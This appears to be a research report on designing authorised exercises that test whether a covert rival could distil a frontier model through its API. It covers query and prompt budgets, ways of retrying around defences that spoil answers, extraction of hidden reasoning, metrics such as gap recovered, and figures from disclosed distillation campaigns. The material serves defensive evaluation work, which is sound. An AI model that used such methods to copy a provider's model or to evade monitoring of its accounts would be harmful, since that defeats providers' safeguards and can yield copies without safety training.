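# Testing whether a covert adversary could distil a deployed frontier AI model: how to design the exercise and read its results

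## What distillation through an API is and what a test of it consists of

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and AI companies now use it routinely on their own models. For instance, Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

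Distillation is also a problem for any company that sells access to a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. Customers' programs send requests to the model and receive answers through a paid connection called an API (application programming interface). The company keeps the model's weights, a file of numbers probably several terabytes in size, on machines it controls. However well it guards them, a rival can buy the model's answers, which are the company's ordinary product, and train a student model on them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, points out that distillation bypasses the protections US companies have paid for to secure their weights, because it does not require access to the weights.

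A developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator can test how good a copy of a deployed model a rival could make in secret while the provider tries to stop it. This report calls an authorised test of this kind an exercise. Knowing what the rival would do helps in designing one.

### From prompts to a student

The adversary starts with prompts, each of which draws out a particular skill, such as programming or mathematical proof, so the choice of prompts largely determines what the student can learn. Good prompts are hard to produce in bulk. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the adversary has, from the query budget, the total number of requests it can make. With 5,000 prompts and 20,000 requests, an adversary can send every prompt four times, or send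 each once and use the remaining 15,000 requests to retry those the teacher got wrong.

The adversary then collects the teacher's answers, and the API limits what these contain. In the 2015 version of distillation, the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities. For a picture of a wolf, it received the label "wolf" and also the probability the teacher gave to "dog". Outside customers rarely get these probabilities. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences, notes that a student distilled through an API learns only from the teacher's output, without the underlying scores. Some of the most useful text may be missing as well. Current models write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the answer, which providers often hide or show only in summary. Libon and colleagues use the term "interface profile" for what the API lets a user send, what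 the provider does to the output before returning it, and what the user gets back.

The adversary now has a collection of pairs, each a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and trains the student to reproduce the answers. This is supervised fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ so that the teacher's answers become more probable. In symbols, it minimises

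$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Nothing in the formula refers to the inside of the teacher, which is why text is enough.

After fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers, a capable adversary would probably go on to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever led to its successes. A student that never succeeds gives the training nothing to strengthen. To use invented numbers, if a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and each round of training allows 16 attempts, about 0.16% of rounds will include a success. If fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raises the success rate to one in 20, then $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, of rounds will include one, which is often enough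 for reinforcement learning to work.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems by each method. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers did more to widen the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve accuracy on a single attempt. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy. The students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than a rival laboratory's models would have, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about how much a real adversary would gain. Still, publicly described training pipelines for much larger models, including DeepSeek's, use the same sequence.

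### Other uses of a teacher

Imitation is the most obvious use of a model's outputs, but CNAS lists four: writing synthetic training examples, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data that the adversary already has (removing duplicates, or examples with subtly faulty reasoning), and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for tasks that no simple program can check. For example, it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has translated an entire codebase into another programming language with every connected feature intact, and a rival without such a model can use one through an API. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which disclosed three campaigns against its Claude models, adds another use: generating the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that a student needs to practise on.

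CNAS counts grading as a method of distillation, while Javaheri and colleagues describe it as a way to improve a rival model without distillation. The label hardly matters for an exercise, because a test team that only collects answers to imitate will learn nothing about an adversary whose student writes its own answers and has the teacher grade them. That adversary also needs the teacher throughout training, not only beforehand, so a provider that closes the adversary's accounts in the third week interrupts the training itself. OpenAI's rules cover grading too. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the usage policies OpenAI brought into force on 20 November 2026 forbid anyone building a substitute for its models from using them to create training data or tasks, to score or rank, or to select data.

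### Theft, extraction and authorised distillation

Distillation gives a rival much less than stealing the weights would. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can modify it at will. Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the Senate committee that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. It works only as one part of a larger training effort, which it lets the rival speed up or partly skip. The rival still needs a base model, computing power and people who know how to train models.

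Researchers have been copying simple models through prediction APIs since 2016, and in 2024 a team used carefully designed queries to recover part of the weights of production language models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) sketches this history. The recovered weights were projection layers, a small part of each model. An adversary can distil a model with standard fine-tuning tools, without recovering its weights or knowing its architecture, so an exercise that looked for leaked weights would not test for distillation.

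Extracting training data is also different from distillation. The attacker wants the texts that the teacher learned from, and tries to get them by breaking into the company that holds them or by getting the model to repeat passages it has memorised. In distillation, the teacher writes new text on request. The two can overlap in law. Toner notes that if distillation let a rival recreate a competitor's training data, it might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. But distillation requires no break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, says that the operators of a campaign against the company's hidden reasoning manipulated their interactions with the model, and did not break the company's encryption or compromise a database.

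Authorised distillation is the hardest of these to tell apart from adversarial distillation, because the two can be mechanically the same. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes two authorised kinds, distillation inside a company and distillation under the licence of an open model. A company working on its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations, which no outsider sees. Some providers sell distillation tools to business customers. Adversarial distillation differs in being done without permission and usually in secret, but neither difference shows in a single request for a worked solution to a hard problem. A fair test of a provider's defences therefore has to count the honest customers they block.

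### Why a copy may lack the teacher's safeguards

Much of the worry about distillation concerns safety more than lost revenue. A student model trained on a hundred thousand answers to programming questions learns to program, but it gets little practice in refusing dangerous requests if hardly any of those answers are refusals. Providers also screen requests and responses with separate classifiers and monitor accounts, and distillation copies neither safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little, if any, of the source model's safety training.

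*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), company research from the AI firm CTGT, reports a small experiment in which American student models learned a skill from a Chinese teacher but not a behavioural limit. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched control questions. After training on its outputs, the students improved at financial reasoning, but their censorship scores stayed at the level of the untouched base model. Censorship is not a safeguard against bioweapons, and a student trained on many refusals would presumably learn to refuse, so the finding supports only the claim that a distilled model may lack its teacher's safeguards.

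Safeguards on the teacher do limit the copy in another way, since a question the teacher declines yields no useful example. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that the blocks on cybersecurity questions in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 defeated an attempt to distil that skill. But it would be risky to rely on this. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trained students on records of programming and permitted, defensive security work, then tested them on exploiting software flaws. OpenAI concluded that full reasoning traces in bulk can teach skills beyond the original tasks. To find out whether a dangerous ability has transferred, an evaluator has to test the student for it.

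### The two halves of an exercise

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the adversary can obtain and how much computing power it has for training. An exercise has two corresponding tests. In the collection test, a team playing the adversary gathers teacher outputs while the provider's normal defences are running, and the evaluators record how much it gets before the provider stops it. In the training test, a team trains a student on such outputs and measures how much better it is than the strongest student the adversary could have built without them.

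Suppose the collecting team aims to collect a million answers and the provider shuts down its accounts after 50,000. The provider has blocked 95% of the data, but if a training test shows that a student model gets most of its improvement from the first 50,000 answers, the defence has prevented little. Or suppose the training team goes first, sees no meaningful improvement from 50,000 answers and declares the model hard to distil. If a covert adversary could collect a million, that result applies only to an adversary much weaker than the real one.

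Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. This is a good result for limiting collection. For scale, the same reduction applied to the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Whether even 160,000 exchanges would make a serious training set depends on what they contain and on what the student could already do, which no collection test measures.

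The student model in the training test should learn from the data that the collecting team actually obtains. That data will be messy, with summaries where the team wanted reasoning traces, refusals, perhaps answers that the provider has altered to spoil them for training, and gaps where accounts were closed. If the provider instead exports a clean dataset from its own servers, the training test may still show how bad things could get, but it no longer measures what this adversary would have achieved against these defences.

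### No complete exercise is public

As of early December 2026, no developer, government institute or outside evaluator appears to have published an exercise that combines both halves. Only partial tests exist, though some are quite good.

Among the developers, OpenAI has come closest to such a test, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. 日本時事新聞 describes two measurements from it. In the first, six attacking models tried to extract hidden reasoning, adapting their tactics as they went and seeing only what an outside user would see. Their average success rate at recovering the reasoning behind earlier questions was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its launch defences and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. In the second, OpenAI trained student models from the same starting model on either summaries or full traces and compared their scores. But OpenAI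 supplied the students' training material itself, and a success rate per attempt doesn't show how many traces a patient adversary would collect before its accounts were closed.

The academic work has a different gap, which is that neither study tested whether a provider would notice the outputs being collected. Javaheri and colleagues took real outputs from the APIs of three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and trained their student models with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They say every earlier evaluation they know of, including Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, measures the student straight after fine-tuning. Libon and colleagues used 5,231 prompts and an openly available teacher, so they had no provider to evade. Their framework represents account monitoring and rate limits only as a cap on the budgets, and treats everything the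 adversary does on its own computers, including training the student, as free.

Anyone who wants to run a full exercise today therefore has to assemble the procedure from these sources. Libon and colleagues offer a way to specify the adversary, OpenAI's trials provide an example of how to include attackers that adapt, and Javaheri and colleagues describe a training sequence that goes beyond fine-tuning. No published exercise has collected data under live defences and then trained a student on that same data.

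## Stating the question and the measure of success

Before collecting any answers from the teacher, the evaluators have to fix four things: which capability they mean, what level of it matters, by when the adversary has to reach that level, and what they will compare the student with. Without these, the question "Can this model be distilled?" has no useful answer. A student trained on a thousand answers from almost any teacher will learn something, if only the layout of a good answer, and no student is likely to match a frontier teacher at everything.

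The amount of data the adversary needs depends largely on which capability it wants to copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* distinguishes between distilling one targeted skill, such as mathematical reasoning, and distilling a teacher's general ability to follow instructions. Distilling general ability requires prompts from many domains, and typically many more of them. A provider that stops an adversary at 100,000 answers may therefore prevent it from copying the model's general ability but not its mathematical reasoning.

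### What three institutions would ask

A developer protecting a commercial lead might ask whether a rival could use the developer's API to build a model that comes within five points of the developer's own on programming tasks within four months of its launch, when the rival could not have done so without the API. The deadline is short because such leads don't last long. Between December 2025 and June 2026, five models in turn set a new record on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A copy does the developer much less commercial harm if it arrives after the successor to the copied model. A short deadline also makes the rival easier to catch, because it has to send its requests faster.

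A government institute worried about one dangerous skill, such as breaking into company networks, needs to know only whether the student can complete an attack that the models attackers can already download could not. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's institute put the best of these open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. If that gap holds, distillation could give attackers a given cyber skill perhaps half a year early. For a dangerous chemistry skill, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports what share of the gap to a frontier model weaker models recovered, along with results for controls that used no frontier data.

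The question changes most for a body that has to check whether an agreement limiting AI training could be bypassed through API access. No such agreement exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of one. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) and require approval and monitoring above $10^{22}$, while letting people go on using existing AI. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens of teacher output would take about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. That is about 2% of the approval threshold, not counting the base model's own training.

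This body would compare the student with the best model anyone could train under the same limit without the API. Its deadline is also far longer than a developer's. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades, so the main concern is an adversary who collects a few of the teacher's outputs each week for years. The result is most naturally stated in cost or computation. MIRI, which drafted the agreement, examines a different loophole in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), in which an evader spreads a training run over many small clusters of chips. The paper reports that changing one definition would nearly double the evader's cost and require five times as many clusters. An exercise on API access could likewise report how much the teacher's outputs reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability.

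### The gap recovered

Whichever question an institution asks, it needs three scores on the same test. $D$ is the distilled student's score, $T$ is the teacher's, and $B$ is the score of the best alternative, meaning the strongest student the adversary could have built without the teacher's outputs. The gap recovered is

$$G = \frac{D - B}{T - B}.$$

If $G$ is 0, the teacher's outputs did not help the adversary. If it is 1, the student performs as well as the teacher. A negative value means the adversary would have done better without the outputs.

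Suppose the student scores 40 before any further training. The adversary's best efforts without the teacher bring it to 55, and distillation brings it to 64. The teacher scores 80. Then

$$G = \frac{64 - 55}{80 - 55} = \frac{9}{25} = 36\%.$$

An evaluator who wrongly uses the untrained student as the baseline gets $(64 - 40)/(80 - 40) = 60\%$. This is too high because 15 of the 24 points gained are improvement that the adversary could have made without the teacher.

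Published figures often use the untrained student as the baseline, so they need careful reading. The formula comes from Burns and colleagues (2023), who used it to measure how much a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor, with the weak supervisor as the baseline. They called it "performance gap recovered", as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recounts. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) used distillation to train a very small student to summarise and label news articles. The student recovered 58% of the gap in summary quality between the untrained model and the teacher. But a few examples in the prompt gave the untrained model much of the same improvement. The distilled student beat an untrained version forced to write in the required format by 16.8 points, but beat one shown two or three worked examples by only 4.9.

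Leaving out the baseline altogether is worse. *DistillGuard* measures a defence by dividing the score of a student trained on defended outputs by the score of one trained on undefended outputs. When the defence stripped out the reasoning, the student scored 31.4% on a mathematics test, against 67.8% with undefended outputs, a ratio of 0.46. But the student was substantially worse than the model it started from, so $G$ was negative and a sensible adversary would have thrown the data away. A reader who saw only the ratio would think the adversary had kept nearly half of the benefit.

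Libon and colleagues also saw some distilled students fall below the undistilled baseline, but showed that a slightly more capable attacker could exceed that baseline under the same limits. A negative $G$ may therefore mean only that the training team did not try very hard.

### What counts as the best alternative

$B$ is the hardest of the three scores to measure, because it depends on what a competent adversary would have done instead. Libon and colleagues suggest setting the attacker's budgets relative to its next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch. By the same logic, if the adversary spends two million dollars on API access, the best alternative should get two million dollars' worth of extra computing time or human-written data.

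An obvious candidate for the baseline is the adversary's own reinforcement learning, which beat distillation in almost all of Javaheri and colleagues' comparisons when each was used alone. A baseline without it would understate what any serious laboratory could do without the teacher. The distilled student needs the same reinforcement learning. If an evaluator measures $B$ after reinforcement learning and $D$ before it, the teacher will look less useful than it is.

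The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter student from a 14-billion-parameter teacher on mathematics and science problems. The student gained 10.3 points, which was 44.5% of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher. Reinforcement learning without the teacher took the same student to 38.5%, within 3.6 points of the teacher. Their figures imply that the distilled student scored about 29%, so $G$ is roughly −260% against the reinforcement-learning baseline. That figure is so large partly because the remaining gap is small, a problem discussed below. The study did not test distillation through an API. Its method has the teacher score each token of the student's own attempts, which requires probabilities that API customers rarely get.

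An adversary does get those probabilities from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, which makes it a serious alternative teacher. Its reasoning is visible, and no provider can monitor the adversary's account or cut off access halfway through. It is weaker than the frontier model, but a weaker teacher sometimes works better. When Acikgoz and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one, their student's score fell from 32.7% to 29.3%. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two stronger teachers each lowered the score of a student that had already been trained. Both results come from small students and from methods that score the student's own attempts. A frontier teacher could still be useful through an API, but evaluators can't assume an open-weight teacher is worse without trying it.

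The baseline should also start from the strongest suitable open model, not a typical or famous one, because an adversary would pick the strongest. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months on average in early 2026, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The two bodies roughly agree about DeepSeek, since V4 Pro scores slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch's index and came out eight and a half months after it. Epoch's average lag is shorter because other open models were stronger.

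The baseline $B$ should also carry a date. In July 2026 CAISI judged the open model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December. A baseline built in the spring could not have used GLM-5.2, and an exercise that reuses an old $B$ will overstate what distillation adds.

Some open-weight models may owe part of their ability to earlier distillation of frontier models. This does not matter to an institution asking what one adversary gains today, because the adversary can download the model whatever its history. But if the institution is asking what would happen if all providers prevented distillation, the baseline is too high, and I know of no clean way to correct it.

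The training test needs a separate run for each serious candidate, and $B$ is the highest score from those runs. In the worked example, if combining reinforcement learning with an open-weight teacher raised the best alternative's score from 55 to 58, $G$ would fall from 36% to 27%.

### From points to months

A share of a gap means little to a board or a minister, who will want to know how much sooner the adversary gets there. If the best alternative would improve by $r$ points a month, then

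$$\text{time gained} = \frac{D - B}{r}.$$

In the worked example, the adversary would improve by 1.5 points a month without the teacher, so the 9-point gain lets it reach 64 six months sooner.

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index of broad capability has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gain of nine points would be worth nearly eight months. But this is the frontier's rate, and the adversary may be slower. If a laboratory short of chips improved by 0.75 points a month, the same nine points would save it a full year, so distillation can save the most time for rivals that would progress slowest on their own.

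The conversion is rough even with good data. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points on Epoch's index. Dividing by 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months, but Epoch's estimate is four months. The difference is partly because the frontier rose 6.6 points between December 2025 and April 2026, faster than its long-run average. Evaluators would do better to look up when comparable models reached the scores $B$ and $D$, and to report a range.

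They also have to compare the two students at the same date. Suppose the adversary needs three months to collect the data and train on it. If the best alternative improves by 1.5 points a month, it will have risen from 55 to 59.5 by then. The student's score of 64 is then 4.5 points ahead, which is a gain of three months. Comparing it with the earlier score of 55 would give six months.

### When the ratio misleads

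Because $G$ is a ratio, it is unreliable when the teacher scores only slightly above the best alternative. In the worked example, where the gap is 25 points, an error of three points either way in $B$ moves $G$ between 27% and 43%. With a gap of 3.6 points, as in the comparison from Acikgoz and colleagues, $G$ could take almost any value. If the best alternative outscores the teacher, the denominator is negative and the ratio is meaningless; *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks such cases as invalid. Chaganti reports the difference in points beside every ratio and flags the tests on which the teacher and the untrained model score about the same. Any exercise should do the same, and should also report the three scores with their margins of error.

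Saturated tests, on which every good model scores near the maximum, cause a related problem. Say the best alternative scores 93%, the student 95% and the teacher 96% on a test of 200 questions. $G$ is a high 67%, but the student leads the best alternative by only four questions, or 2 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 4.6 percentage points if the scores are independent. The teacher may also be far better than both models at problems too hard to be on the test, in which case the true gap is much wider and the student has recovered a smaller share of it. The remedy is a harder test, on which the teacher scores well above the best alternative but still fails some questions.

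Averaging scores can hide as much as a ceiling does. Chaganti's student recovered 92% of the gap on getting the length of summaries right but only 12% on keeping them faithful to the article. An evaluator who averaged the two would report moderate success, even though the student had mostly learned the format. For a similar reason, evaluators should report $G$ separately for each capability the institution named at the start.

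Some skills matter little until the student passes a threshold. Suppose a model becomes useful for a certain attack only at a score of 70. In the worked example, $G$ is 36%, but the student scores 64 and is still not useful for the attack. If the best alternative instead scored 68, the student 71 and the teacher 95, $G$ would be only 11%, but distillation would have taken the adversary past the threshold. For the government institute, the useful results are the probability that the student passes the threshold, the probability that the best alternative does, and the date by which the best alternative would pass it anyway. If both already pass, restricting the API would not keep the skill from this adversary. The institution should fix the threshold before it sees the scores, particularly if the result could trigger a restriction on access.

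$G$ also depends on the scale used to measure success, especially for long tasks. An attack might have 20 steps that must all succeed, with each step's outcome independent of the others. If the best alternative completes each step 90% of the time, the student 95% and the teacher 98%, then $G$ measured on single steps is 63%. Their chances of finishing the whole attack are 12%, 36% and 67%, which gives a $G$ of 43%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant because the institute is worried about whole attacks.

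### Matching the ability or matching the answers

All of this assumes the adversary wants a model that is good at the task. It might instead want one that behaves like the teacher, mistakes included. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction for attacks that copy a model through its prediction service. Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is the probability that it gives the same answer as the original.

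The two goals conflict whenever the teacher makes mistakes. If a teacher answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly, a perfect copy also scores 80. A student that scores 90 has to disagree with the teacher on at least ten questions, which makes it a more valuable model even though it is a worse copy.

Fidelity is also much harder to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues proved that reproducing some networks exactly takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. They considered matching the original's accuracy the easiest of their goals. Even ordinary distillation inside a laboratory often falls short of fidelity. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) describes students that made very different predictions from their teachers despite having the capacity to match them perfectly.

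In language models too, a student can match its teacher more closely without scoring better. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of up to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. In mathematics, they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's score and how often it agreed with its teacher, and some strong students did not follow the teacher's reasoning steps. Acikgoz and colleagues distilled a student that had already been through reinforcement learning. Its probabilities moved steadily closer to the teacher's during training, while its accuracy fell from 38.5% to 28.4%.

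A developer worried about its commercial lead, an institute worried about a dangerous skill, and a body checking a training limit should therefore all measure what the student can do and ignore how much it sounds like the teacher. Style is a poor guide to what the student has learned, because it may copy the teacher's phrasing and learn little else, or learn a great deal and still write in its own style.

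Fidelity is the right measure for an adversary who wants a private stand-in for the deployed model, to rehearse attacks where the provider can't see them. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. The formula for $G$ still works if the scores are rates of agreement with the teacher. The ceiling $T$ is then the teacher's rate of agreement with itself, which can be below 100% because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the teacher repeats its own answer 90% of the time, the best alternative agrees with the teacher 60% of the time, and the distilled student agrees with it 75% of the time. The student has then closed half the gap between the best alternative and the ceiling.

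## Choosing the adversary to imitate

Two of the three scores used to calculate the gap recovered depend on the adversary. A richer rival collects more answers and trains a better student, which raises $D$. It would also do better without the teacher, which raises $B$. Before measuring either score, the evaluators therefore have to describe the adversary in enough detail that a second team could imitate it.

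### Two budgets and an interface

Libon and colleagues define an adversary by its query budget, data budget and interface profile, and argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies all three.

The adversary needs separate budgets for requests and prompts because another request costs a few cents, while another good prompt takes someone work to produce. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts fine-tuning sets at about a million prompts and says getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. Most studies nevertheless send each prompt only once, so they use a single number for both budgets.

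That shortcut can reverse the verdict on a defence. Suppose a defence spoils half of the teacher's answers at random, and the adversary can tell which ones. With 5,000 prompts and 5,000 requests, the adversary ends up with about 2,500 good answers. With 20,000 requests, it can try each prompt up to four times. The chance of at least one good answer per prompt is then $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, so it ends up with about 4,700. The same defence now blocks 6% of the data instead of half.

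A defence can also look stronger than it is if the test team has too few distinct prompts. Suppose the provider stops the team after 100,000 requests, but the team had only 5,000 prompts and sent each one 20 times. Its student model has trained on answers to only 5,000 problems and may improve very little. A real adversary with 100,000 prompts would get answers to 100,000 different problems before the provider stopped it at the same point.

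The interface profile determines how much a student model can learn from each answer. Some APIs let users set how random the answers are or write the first words of the model's reply. In one experiment by Libon and colleagues, adding one input option let student models recover nearly all of the accuracy they had lost to a defence. Providers often change these options, so a conclusion about last year's API may not hold for this year's. For example, Anthropic stopped letting users write the start of the reply from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards.

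Libon and colleagues give three principles for choosing the values:

- The budgets should reflect what a real attacker could afford, whatever the size of the benchmark the evaluators happen to be using.
- The interface profile should match the API on which the defence will run, and the evaluators should repeat the test when that API changes.
- The results should cover several adversaries.

They also suggest a way to set the query budget without intelligence about the adversary. A defence that spoils answers spoils them for honest customers too, who then have to ask again. If an honest customer needs two attempts on average to get a correct answer, the adversary should have at least two requests per prompt, because it has no reason to accept a tighter limit than an ordinary user. They call this the matched-utility budget, and it grows as the defence degrades the service.

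### The costs the framework leaves out

Libon and colleagues count only requests and prompts, because a provider controls access to its API but not the adversary's own computers. This rule is sensible for judging a defence. To predict what a particular adversary would achieve, the evaluators also have to account for its training compute, base model, staff and time.

Fine-tuning needs so little compute that treating local compute as free is nearly right for this stage. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about 500 hours, which would cost about $1,500 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

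It is badly wrong for reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating the student's own attempts takes most of the compute, and that another model's outputs can't replace them. Rivals differ greatly in how much they can spend on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

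The base model matters as much as the data. Epoch AI lists scores on a mathematics competition test for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and for students distilled from it. The teacher scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. An exercise that trains a very small student to save money imitates an unlikely adversary, since much larger open models are free to download.

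Staffing needs are harder to estimate. Interconnects mentions many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. Finding a teacher that works takes people who have trained models before and time for failed attempts. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, support sanctions against the companies involved, but they also say that integrating another model's outputs is a real research challenge and that the size of the gain is disputed. If the training team has only three weeks and one attempt, a poor student may only show that the team needed more time.

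### Grades of attacker

Security analysts already have a scale for some of these resources. RAND, an American research organisation, published five grades of attacker in a 2024 study of how to protect model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same grades to the theft of training know-how.

| Grade | Roughly equivalent to | Time | Budget for the operation |
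|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources behind them | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

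Unlike the two budgets, the grades give evaluators a shared vocabulary for people, time and money. The grades also offer a good way to report the result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what it would take to protect a given asset against an attacker of a given grade, and let each organisation decide which attackers it has to stop. A provider can likewise report that its defences held against ten people with $1 million and several months, and make no claim about stronger attackers.

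But RAND built the scale for break-ins. Its 2024 study lists distillation as a method of attack but excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, and RAND doesn't mention a base model or training chips in any of the grades. Each grade also includes all the abilities of the grades below it, whereas a distillation adversary can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A gang of skilled fraudsters might open thousands of accounts but not know how to train a model, and a good university group could have the opposite problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about stolen training recipes, which are valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use them, though a thief could sell one to a better-equipped buyer. A fraudster could likewise sell a collection of the teacher model's answers.

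### What the disclosed campaigns looked like

The most detailed public figures on distillation campaigns come from Anthropic, which disclosed three in February 2026. Together they involved over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax targeted programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot targeted more capabilities, including data analysis and computer vision, and DeepSeek's requests covered reasoning and grading.

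MiniMax made nearly 90 times as many requests as DeepSeek, the best known of the three, so a laboratory's size or fame is a poor guide to how many queries it will make. Lambert thinks a small team at DeepSeek probably ran its campaign without much of the company knowing, and he expects the campaign to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models.

CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and multiplied by the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax. The average implied by the estimate, roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, therefore reflects that assumption and is not an independent measurement. If the true average were 5,000, the total would be about 80 billion. Anthropic could replace the assumption with a count from its own logs, and any provider running an exercise should count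 tokens from its logs too.

For comparison, CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data totalled 6.4 billion tokens. Epoch AI also reports that about 4 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. CNAS concludes that the extracted data, even divided among the three companies, exceeds R1's fine-tuning set by orders of magnitude. An equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The real shares were also far from equal, and on Lambert's assumption DeepSeek got 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than either figure for R1.

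The API bill depends on the price per token, which varies by model and is usually higher for output than for input. The three campaigns together would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million at an illustrative average of $10 per million tokens, and $3.75 million to $10 million at $25. Evaluators should use the provider's price at the time of the exercise. At $10, a collection as large as R1's fine-tuning set would cost $40,000 to $64,000, which alone would not deter a small start-up. Much of the data might be less useful than R1's, though, since a commercial API may return only summaries of the reasoning.

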